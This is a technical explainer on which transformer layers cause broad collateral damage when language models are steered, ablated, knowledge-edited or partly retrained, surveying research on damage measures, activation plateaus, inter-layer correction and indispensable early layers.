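# Which Layers of a Language Model Cause Broad Collateral Damage When Edited

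## What is edited, and what counts as collateral damage

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar steps called layers. People often want to change one thing about a trained model, such as making it flatter users less, correcting an outdated fact, or shrinking it so that it costs less to run. They can add a vector to the model's internal activations, remove a layer, rewrite a fact in the weights, or train a few layers further. Sometimes the change also damages unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or the ability to end an answer. The same kind of change can be harmless at one layer and cause severe damage at another.

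### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, numbered from 0 (nearest the input) to 31. Every layer computes something from the vector at each token position and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

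Each layer contains two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information between positions. For each token, it takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the content. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function, and then uses a matrix called the down-projection to return the result to the original number of dimensions and write it into the residual stream. Before each sublayer, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard length, so the sublayer's output depends almost entirely on the vector's direction rather than its original length.

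Write $x_\ell$ for the residual stream as it leaves layer $\ell$, leaving out the token position. One layer then does this:

$$a_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{\ell-1}))$$

$$x_\ell = a_\ell + W^{\mathrm{down}}_\ell\,\sigma\!\left(W^{\mathrm{up}}_\ell\,\mathrm{Norm}(a_\ell)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $x_{-1}$ is the vector of the input token. Architectures differ (Llama's MLP has an extra gate, and the older model GPT-J runs its two sublayers side by side), but they all add the sublayers' outputs to the running vector. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. A change at layer $\ell$ therefore affects the input to every later layer and, through the chosen tokens, the input to every later step.

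Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is the layer's index divided by the index of the last layer. Layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B has a relative depth of 13/31, or 0.42. The nearest match in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, is layer 11.

### Five ways to change a finished model

| Intervention | Notation | Does it persist in the weights? |
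|---|---|---|
| Steering | $x_\ell \leftarrow x_\ell + \alpha v$ | No |
| Layer ablation | $x_\ell \leftarrow x_{\ell-1}$ | Only if the developer deletes the layer for good |
| Directional ablation | $x_\ell \leftarrow x_\ell - (u^\top x_\ell)\,u$ | No, unless the developer also removes $u$ from the matrices that write to the stream |
| Knowledge editing | $W^{\mathrm{down}}_\ell \leftarrow W^{\mathrm{down}}_\ell + \Delta$ | Yes |
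| Training selected layers | $\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \gamma\,\nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}$, for chosen $\ell$ only | Yes |

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a common method to compute the steering direction $v$. He takes questions with two opposed answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, records the residual stream at one layer for both, and averages the differences. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its direction.

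Layer ablation skips a layer. Since a layer only adds to the stream, skipping it is the same as setting its additions to zero. Directional ablation keeps the layer running and removes the stream's component along one direction $u$ of length 1. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that this method can only erase a direction and cannot strengthen or merely weaken it.

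Knowledge editing treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and changes the weights so that a prompt with the same subject and relation yields a new object. ROME, a widely studied method, adds a rank-one matrix (the product of a column vector and a row vector) to the MLP down-projection of one layer. Its successor MEMIT spreads the update over several layers. Training selected layers is ordinary gradient descent on a loss $\mathcal{L}$, with step size $\gamma$ and the other layers frozen. Developers often use LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, applies LoRA only to layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google with 26 layers.

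How serious the damage is depends partly on how long the change lasts. An edit or a training run stays in the weights and affects every later input, including those unrelated to its purpose, whereas an operator can end a steering vector's effect by switching it off between requests.

### Collateral damage, its borders and its size

Collateral damage is any change in a behaviour or ability that the person making the intervention did not mean to affect. The comparison is always with the same model before the change, on the same inputs. Let $m_k$ be the score on an unrelated behaviour $k$, scaled so that 0 is worst and 1 is best. The damage to that behaviour from an intervention at layer $\ell$ with strength $s$ is

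$$d_k(\ell, s) = m_k(\text{original model}) - m_k(\text{model changed at } \ell \text{ with strength } s).$$

A positive value is a loss. Negative values also occur, and these unplanned improvements are still a sign that the change reached further than intended.

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of editing a model to name Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump as president of the United States. If the model still answers "Trump", the edit has failed, but this is not collateral damage. If it also answers "Biden" to a reworded question, or draws the right conclusions from the new fact, the edit has generalized as intended. It is collateral damage if the model now names Biden as president of France.

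Researchers on editing can separate intended changes from collateral damage fairly clearly, because their test sets list which prompts fall inside the scope of an edit and which fall outside. Steering has no such list. If a model steered towards honesty also becomes blunter, whether that counts as damage depends on what its operator wanted, and two careful people could judge it differently. Losses in arithmetic, grammar or general knowledge are clearly damage, because no one steering for honesty wants to change those abilities.

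Collapse is the most severe damage, where the model no longer produces usable text. Yang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert a single fact into GPT-J, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The model could no longer write coherently and scored about as well as guessing on three standard tasks. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports a similar case, in which one edit placing China in Antarctica raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 50-fold. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses the term more loosely, placing the "collapse point" where a combined score for editing success falls below a threshold. A model could cross that threshold and still write coherently.

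Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage by changes in a model's activations rather than its behaviour. If steering moves an activation from $h$ to $x$, the damage is the expected value of $(f^\top(x-h))^2$ over all meaningful directions $f$ other than the target. This quantity can be minimized directly, and on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct it tracked losses on six benchmarks with correlations stronger than −0.9. It is still a proxy, because a shift in activations does no harm unless it changes an output, so this report uses the behavioural definition.

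A single damage score also combines two different things. Breadth is how many unrelated behaviours change by more than chance, and severity is how much each one changes. Yang and colleagues (2026) measure eleven side effects of steering, scale each to its natural range and take the plain average. If a model loses one of the eleven abilities entirely and keeps the other ten, its average damage is 1/11, or about 0.09. A model that gets nine percentage points worse at everything has about the same average, but its damage is broad and mild rather than narrow and total, and probably needs a different explanation. Averaging also lets gains cancel losses. Breadth is more useful than severity for identifying fragile layers, because editing a layer that many abilities share should hurt many of them at once.

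### How researchers measure it

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. Over $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_{1},\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The text should come from people. A model stuck in a loop finds its own output very easy to predict, and perplexity on that output can look excellent. Yang and colleagues (2024) brought three models to 23 different levels of perplexity by editing them and found that task performance fell as perplexity rose. They recommend it as an alarm for drastic change and do not offer it as a fine comparison of ability.

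KL divergence compares the original and edited models' full probability distributions for the next token. Averaged over text unrelated to the edit, it detects small shifts that don't change the most likely token, but it doesn't measure whether those shifts are harmful.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on a standard test, such as MMLU for academic knowledge or GSM8K for school mathematics. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and evaluators usually score these by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, without having it write an answer.

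Knowledge editing has its own measure of collateral damage, called locality or specificity. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) defines it as the rate at which predictions on out-of-scope prompts stay the same after the edit. In the popular CounterFact dataset, these prompts concern subjects related to the edited one, and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the original answer than to the newly inserted one.

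Judged coherence is a grade that a second language model gives the output after reading it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) have a judge rate fluency, structure and grammar from 0 to 100. They accept only steering settings that keep at least 90% of the score of the well-behaved, unsteered model. Both model judges and human raters are noisy. In a small validation that Yang and colleagues (2026) cite for their own judge, five human raters correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the model.

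### The damage profile

The damage profile for behaviour $k$ is the curve of $d_k$ against the layer $\ell$, with the kind of intervention and its strength held fixed. Layer ablation gives one curve per behaviour, since a layer is either removed or kept, while steering gives a separate curve for each strength. Herbster and colleagues ran a steering sweep of this kind on the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with several coefficients at each layer. The typical length of the residual stream varies with depth, so a fair comparison between layers fixes the relative perturbation strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer.

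Few studies measure damage at every layer. Raj chose the layer that changed the target behaviour most and measured damage only there. Yang and colleagues (2026) applied all their single-layer steering methods at layer 20, which is at a relative depth of 0.80 in the smaller of their two models and 0.49 in the larger. Results from one layer per model cannot show whether editing a neighbouring layer would have caused less damage.

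### Why one measure is not enough

A steered model can lose little accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks but much more on other tasks. Raj selected steering settings under the rule that none of three multiple-choice benchmarks should lose more than 3 percentage points, with a margin for statistical error. With those settings fixed, accuracy on GSM8K, where the model must write out its solution, fell by 10.24 points on average over four models and seven behaviours. The test had only 64 questions, so the average is more reliable than any individual result, and 42 of the 56 settings showed no statistically clear loss. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a modest 6.63%.

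Raj also tested the models on free-form answers. Llama 3.1 failed to finish within 4,096 tokens on seven of 24 prompts when he steered it away from refusing requests, and on five of 24 when he steered it towards making things up. The other three models always finished. Only 12 of the 288 answers across all models and behaviours were affected, but they include more than a quarter of Llama 3.1's answers in the refusal condition. Raj removed these cases before the judge scored the answers, so the scores leave out the worst failures.

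A model can keep its multiple-choice score despite such damage because the right option only has to be more probable than three wrong ones, at one point in the text. In free generation, the right token usually has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary at each step, and each mistake becomes part of the input for the next step. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B after setting half of its weights to zero, which differs from the five interventions above but still allows a clean test of the measures. The test kept only questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats. For 12% of the English questions, 39% of the Swahili ones and 50% of the Bengali ones, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list but could no longer produce it. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically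 dropped to third or fourth place. The grading is strict. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the pruned model replied "the 15th century", which was marked wrong because the reference answer was "Around 1427".

The choice of measure can also change which layers appear to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of given answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter, which on its own would suggest that most of the network is safe to edit. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deep layers also hurt performance.

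Tests that score generated answers can also miss damage. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that Mistral 7B without its layer 24 kept its task scores but rambled on after each valid answer, which a grader looking only for the answer will miss. In Qwen and Llama, they found that removing certain layers wrecked mathematics and coding while the text stayed fluent, so a grader judging only coherence would have missed the damage. In knowledge editing, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe an edit to GPT-2-XL that had a perfect locality score but left the model with a perplexity of 6,274 and 55% accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense on which guessing gives 50%. Another edit scored zero on locality but left the model with 71% accuracy on PIQA.

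Showing that a layer is fragile therefore requires testing several unrelated abilities, at least one of them in free text, and comparing the layer with others edited at equal strength. It also requires more than one kind of intervention, since adding a steering vector at a layer might do little damage even if removing the layer does a lot. Is there a range of layers where most interventions cause broad damage?

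## How a change at one layer grows or fades in later layers

A common argument places the most dangerous interventions at the start of the network. It has three premises:

1. A change at one layer enters the input of every later layer.
2. Later layers amplify the change more than they absorb it.
3. The changes under comparison are equally large relative to the residual stream at their own layers.

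If so, a change at layer 3 passes through more amplifying layers than a change at layer 25 and is larger when it reaches the output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar expectation for removed components, that losing an important one may set off cascading failures that break the network. By the same reasoning, training should cause cascade disruption, where a trained change in one layer alters the inputs of all later layers, including on ordinary text.

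A change at one layer alters the input to every later layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what is already there. In Llama 3.1 8B, a change at layer 5 reaches 26 later layers, while a change at layer 25 reaches only six. But a layer that receives a changed input may still produce much the same output. When McGrath and colleagues removed single attention sublayers from a model with 7 billion parameters, typically only a few later layers changed their contribution to the prediction.

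### Comparing layers at equal relative strength

Raj writes the relative perturbation strength of a steering vector as

$$\eta = \frac{\|\alpha v_\ell\|}{r_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_\ell\|\right].$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the average length of the unsteered stream. The ratio matters more than the raw length because normalization scales the added vector together with the rest of the stream, so each sublayer receives it only in proportion to everything else.

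Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that $r_\ell$ generally grows from layer to layer on natural text. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it grows fast in the early layers, stays stable in the middle and rises steeply near the output. The average should leave out the first token, where a few massive activations can dominate the length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that in Llama 2 7B these activations appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest entries jump early and then stay level for many layers in Qwen2.5, but grow gradually in Gemma.

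Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10, at right angles to the residual stream, first at an early layer where the stream has length 20 and then at a late layer where it has length 200. The early addition has a relative strength of 0.5 and turns the stream by about 27 degrees. The late one has a relative strength of 0.05 and turns it by less than 3 degrees. If the early addition does more damage, that is weak evidence that the early layer is more fragile, because the addition there was ten times as strong relative to the stream. A fair comparison would use a vector of length 100 at the late layer.

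Equal relative strength makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the argument harder to sustain. Let $G_\ell$ be the factor by which the later layers multiply the length of a change made at layer $\ell$. When the change leaves the last of the model's $L$ layers, its size relative to the stream is

$$\eta_{\text{final}} = \eta \, G_\ell \, \frac{r_\ell}{r_{L-1}}.$$

At a relative strength of 0.5, the early vector in the example has length 10 and the late one length 100. If no later layer responds to either vector and the stream still has length 200 at the end, the early change amounts to 5% of the stream's length and the late change to 50%. The early change would have to grow tenfold to match the late one. Earlier changes therefore end up larger only if they grow faster than the stream.

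### What normalization removes and what it lets through

Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, work out what this does to a small change $\delta$. Leaving aside the learned scaling of individual entries, for a stream $x$ with $D$ entries,

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{Norm}(x) \approx \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\|x\|}\left(\delta - \frac{x^\top\delta}{\|x\|^2}\,x\right).$$

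The bracket removes the part of the change that points along the stream, and the factor in front makes the rest smaller when the stream is longer. If the vector of length 10 points in the same direction as a stream of length 20, the stream grows to 30 and the next sublayer receives the same input as before. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, the bracket removes none of it.

Even a change only in the residual stream's length can have some effect on later layers. Each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream, but the stream itself keeps its new length. If that length grows from 20 to 30, for example, the same addition from a later layer changes the stream's direction less.

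The same distinction applies to changes in the weights. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, consider what happens when every weight $w$ in a matrix becomes $aw+b$. The factor $a$ rescales the matrix's outputs, and they argue that the next normalization absorbs this. The constant $b$ adds the same offset to every output, which normalization does not remove and the residual stream only partly dilutes. They say this is why early layers were more sensitive in their compression experiments. This fits with the stream having a smaller norm in early layers, where a given offset is a larger share of the total. However, normalization absorbs $a$ exactly only if the whole stream changes by the same factor. If one layer's addition doubles and the rest of the stream stays the same, the sum points in a new direction.

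### How very small changes spread

Jaca and colleagues also repeated the layer-by-layer analysis in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and measured amplification directly in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They computed how much each sublayer stretches a small change to its input. On average, the MLPs stretched a change in a random direction in all but the first few layers, most strongly towards the end of the model. Attention stretched changes in its most sensitive direction at every layer.

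These figures are weaker evidence for amplification than they seem. They describe only the sublayers, which receive the change after normalization has shrunk it in proportion to the norm of the residual stream. The stretching is also strongest near the output, where it affects late changes too, so it makes early changes grow little more than late ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the input vector of one token by a tiny amount and followed the difference through every layer. The absolute length of the difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle and shrank in the last ones. If the stream in this model grows as it does in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, some of the early growth only matches the stream's own growth, and near the output the difference shrinks relative to the stream. On this evidence, the first few layers could be special, but there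 is no reason to expect more damage at layer 10 than at layer 20.

The nudges were between 0.00025 and 0.0005 in length, close to the limits of the model's 16-bit arithmetic and far smaller than any useful steering vector. At that scale, doubling the nudge doubled its effect. The effect was less regular over the generated text. The original and nudged runs usually produced the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their activations could shrink. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged. A change can therefore fade through the layers and still grow later, as the model continues from its own output.

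### Plateaus and their edges

Larger changes do not have proportional effects. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, showed this by blending the activations of two prompts. One pair was the same sentence about a house at the end of a street, ending in "was very" in one version and "was in" in the other. They recorded the stream at the last token after the first layer, which gave a vector $A$ for one prompt and $B$ for the other. They then ran the first prompt again with a blend of the two in place of $A$, and measured how far the output of the last layer, $F$, had moved:

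$$d(t) = \left\|F(A) - F\big(A + t(B-A)\big)\right\|, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

For dissimilar prompts, $d$ stayed nearly flat at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and was nearly flat again afterwards. It would have risen in a straight line if the model had passed changes on in proportion. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus, and a set of activations that all lead to nearly the same output is called a stable region. In a small Qwen2 model, $d$ rose in an almost straight line for two prompts that differed only in "mist" and "dust", which suggests that both activations lay in one stable region. The lines were also nearly straight in models with random weights. The jump became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 7 billion parameters.

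Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, inserted the blend at different layers of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Inserting it earlier made the curve's plateaus flatter and the jump between them sharper. Most of this effect came from the number of layers between the insertion and the measurement, although early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than the same number of late layers did.

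They also traced where the plateaus come from. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. A variant of GPT-2 Large without normalization gave almost the same curves, so normalization is clearly not necessary for plateaus. However, that variant started out as a normal model and lost its normalization in later training, so other parts may have taken over normalization's role.

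This is a serious problem for the premise about amplification, because the additional layers after an early intervention shrink a change that stays within the plateau and magnify one that crosses its edge. An early change may therefore do less harm than a late one at a low strength, but more at a higher strength. Since the gain $G_\ell$ depends on the size of the change as well as on the layer, a sweep over layers at a single strength can give a misleading ranking.

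The absorption also works best around activations the model itself produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found more pronounced plateaus around such activations than around artificial or random ones. Finlayson and colleagues followed artificial activations through the later layers of Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. Real activations grew moderately in length at each step, while artificial ones with the same average and spread often shrank at first and then gradually reached the normal growth rate. The researchers attribute this to the layers drawing unfamiliar activations into basins, the regions that natural text occupies.

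A changed activation can end up in a natural region without recovering its original meaning. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply, far enough to enter the basin for refusals. The model refused to answer, and later tokens also lay in the refusal basin. I expect this kind of correction to protect fluency better than content.

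 Layers that pull a steered activation into the nearest natural region leave readable text behind, whatever that text now says.

Where the activation lands seems to affect how well steering works. When the same researchers steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, the best fixed strength still left 8.2% of the next tokens on ordinary web text in a non-Chinese script. Choosing the strength for each token, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, lowered this to 6.6%. The gain is small, but a gain is expected if steering works by moving activations from one basin to another.

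### Directions that the model absorbs less

The direction of a change matters too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations without changing their length, which separates the effect of direction from that of size. For a direction $d$ of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the rotated activation is

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\; \|x\|\, d.$$

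The study made this change at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which the effect passes a set threshold. The study's main model, Gemma-2-9B, showed plateaus, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception.

The directions came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender or wealth. The test was whether a single concept breaks the plateau more easily than a mixture of two. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two concepts alone, and let $\varphi$ set the proportions of the mixture. The measured angles fit the curve

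$$\left(\frac{\sin\theta\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\theta\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

When $p = 2$, mixtures break the plateau as easily as single concepts, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, and when $p$ is larger they need a stronger push. The median $p$ was 2.30 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. For concept directions, $p$ stayed above 2 in all six models, and in Gemma it also stayed above 2 when the rotation was at layer 5, 10 or 20.

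A theory of how networks compute predicts this pattern. If a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, the features interfere with one another, and the model has to suppress the interference while letting real features through. The researchers call this feature-specific error correction, but they also consider other explanations, such as that plateaus reflect a general robustness learned in training.

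The preference is modest. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that the sine of the angle must be only about 5% larger for an even mixture than for a single concept. The true preference may be stronger, because the concept directions are only estimates of the model's features. In a toy network whose features the researchers knew exactly, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, which means the sine must be 12–15% larger.

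Steering vectors usually come from the same kind of contrasting prompts, so they tend to lie along directions in which changes fade less in later layers. Steering may therefore cause damage at a layer where random noise of the same strength does not. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating the stream by 20 to 30 degrees at layer 2 was enough to make the model write about women or poverty. The early vector in the invented example turned the stream by 27 degrees, which is within that range, while the late one turned it by less than 3 degrees.

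### Repair after a component is removed

Removing a component also makes other parts of the model compensate. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one sublayer's output with its output on a different prompt, which removes the information relevant to the current prompt. They then measured the logit of the most likely next token, which is the model's raw score for that token before scores are converted to probabilities.

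"The Hydra Effect" measures the damage from removing a sublayer in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the logit when all other sublayers keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change when later sublayers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which means that later sublayers reduced the damage instead of amplifying it. In one example, when the researchers removed attention at layer 18, attention at layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

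Some of the recovery comes instead from certain late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score but lower it less when the attention sublayers raise it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In the early layers, by contrast, removing one sublayer had a large total effect and almost no direct effect, so nearly all of the harm came through later layers. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that early damage spreads. But the experiments measured the score of one token on factual prompts, and a model can recover that score without recovering its other abilities.

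*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer has just added, so that the two additions point in partly opposite directions. The pattern appeared in five of seven major open model families, was absent before training, and was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Interventions confirmed that the second layer adjusts its output in response to the first. An early change therefore passes through most of the layers where this correction is strong, unlike a late change, which may pass through none of them.

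### Why the argument cannot locate the worst layer

Only the premise about inputs holds unconditionally. Amplification depends on the size and direction of the change and on the layers it passes through. The evidence for amplification is strongest for the first few layers and for changes that cross the edge of a plateau. Experimenters can choose to make changes equal in relative strength, at least for steering.

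In one experiment, Raj steered four models at seven relative depths from 0.25 to 0.75, always with a relative strength of 0.20, and measured how much steering one behaviour shifted six others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was about 0.036 at a relative depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths, so steering earlier did not always cause a larger shift. The experiment did not test the first quarter of the network, and it measured changes in other behaviours rather than losses of ability.

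The argument also leaves out what the model represents at each depth. In three of the four models, steering changed its intended behaviour most effectively at layers between 0.35 and 0.52 of the model's depth. Side effects may peak there because the model represents many behaviours at that depth, rather than because of what happens to the change in later layers. Two changes that are equally large at the output can still disturb different numbers of abilities.

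In layer ablation, the experimenter cannot set the relative strength of the change, because skipping a layer removes whatever that layer would have added. Suppose an early layer increases the stream's length from 20 to 40. The vector it adds must have a length of at least 20, so skipping the layer removes a vector at least as long as the stream it received. A late layer that increases the length from 200 to 220 may also add a vector of length 20, but that is only a tenth of the length of the stream it received. Skipping the early layer could therefore do far more damage, even if later layers did not amplify either change.

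## Which layers a model cannot lose

A layer is indispensable if the model loses its abilities without it. This is the simplest notion of fragility and the easiest to test, because removing a layer doesn't require choosing the direction or strength of an edit. Experiments give largely consistent results for the first layers, but results for the other layers depend on the task used to test the model.

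### Two ways to measure a layer's importance

Layer ablation measures how far a score falls when the model skips one layer. Write $v(S)$ for the score of a model that keeps only the layers in the set $S$, in their original order, and $A$ for the set of all $L$ layers. The drop from ablating layer $\ell$ is

$$v(A) - v(A \setminus \{\ell\}).$$

This drop describes what the layer contributes when every other layer is present. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members, also counts what the layer contributes to every smaller set:

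$$\phi_\ell = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{\ell\}} \frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{\ell\}) - v(S)\big].$$

When a model is assembled one layer at a time, the rise in score from adding layer $\ell$ depends on which layers are already present. The weights in the Shapley value make it the average of this rise over all possible orders of assembly.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Take an invented model with only two layers, P and Q, and a score between 0 and 1:

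| | Score with both | Score with one | Score with neither | Drop from ablating P | Shapley value of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q do the same job | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P and Q each need the other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Judged by ablation, P looks worthless in the first model and essential in the second, but its Shapley value is the same in both. The ablation drop is more relevant to someone who wants to change one layer of an otherwise intact model, while the Shapley value is more useful to a developer who plans to remove many layers.

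*All for 1-Bit* (2026) uses Shapley values to decide how strongly to compress each layer. It explains that a layer's Shapley value would equal its ablation drop if the errors from different layers were independent and simply added up, because the layer would then contribute the same amount to every set. In a real model, later layers amplify, suppress or compensate for earlier errors, so the two measures can differ.

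These interactions matter more as more layers are removed. A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion subsets of layers, so Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, measured perplexity for a sample of them and trained a small network to predict the rest. In one test, the best single layer to remove was 27, followed by 10 and then 11, but the best pair to remove was 10 and 11. The difference was negligible (a perplexity of 15.43, against 15.45 for removing 27 and 10).

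The gap was much larger when they removed 12 layers from Llama 2 7B. Choosing the layers by estimated Shapley value gave a perplexity of 38 on Wikipedia text. Removing one layer at a time and retesting after each removal gave 58, and scoring every layer only once, in the intact model, gave 158.

### The first layers

An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes an early ablation test on a language model. Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, one at a time and measured how well it still predicted ordinary text. Only layer 0 was crucial, and removing any other layer barely raised perplexity. Earlier work on image classifiers with residual connections had found the same pattern, including the exceptional first layer. The result fits Belrose and colleagues' argument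 that each layer makes a small correction to a running prediction, so removing one has little effect.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, coined the term "cornerstone layers" for the few layers that dominate a model's performance. They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on six sets of multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, has eight networks in place of each MLP and runs only some of them for each token. The researchers removed attention and MLP sublayers separately, which gives more specific results than removing whole layers.

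Exact Shapley values for the 64 sublayers of Llama 3 8B would require $2^{64}$ evaluations. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to about 250 by removing only runs of neighbouring sublayers, and never more than four at once. They reasoned that distant sublayers interact weakly, and that a model missing many sublayers already performs at chance, so removing one more makes no difference. They acknowledge that these shortcuts may bias the estimates.

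With these shortcuts, every sampled model was nearly complete, so the Shapley estimates measure almost the same thing as single ablations. The fact that both methods picked out the same sublayers is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

| Model | Cornerstone sublayers | Share of total Shapley value, top three sublayers | Average drop, cornerstone sublayer removed | Average drop, other sublayer removed |
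|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 3 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | attention 0, MoE 0, MoE 1 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

For Mixtral, the paper's running text lists MoE 3 instead of MoE 1. All of these sublayers are in the first 4% of the model's depth. In the two Llama models, removing one of these sublayers usually reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Mixtral stayed above that level on five of the six tasks, so the term "cornerstone" fits it less well. The researchers hypothesize that cornerstone layers turn the raw token vectors into a form that every later layer needs, but they did not test this.

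Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, connected removal with the growth of errors from layer to layer. They disturbed the input vectors slightly and followed the disturbance through the network. Let $e_\ell$ be the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed residual streams as they leave layer $\ell$. The relative error ratio of that layer is

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\|e_\ell\|^2 / \|x_\ell\|^2}{\|e_{\ell-1}\|^2 / \|x_{\ell-1}\|^2} = \left(\frac{\|e_\ell\|}{\|e_{\ell-1}\|}\right)^2 \left(\frac{\|x_{\ell-1}\|}{\|x_\ell\|}\right)^2.$$

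A ratio above 1 means the error grows relative to the stream, and a ratio below 1 means it shrinks. In GPT-2 Small, layer 0 has a ratio of about 0.25. The error grows to about 5.5 times its length, but the stream grows to 11 times its length, so the relative error halves.

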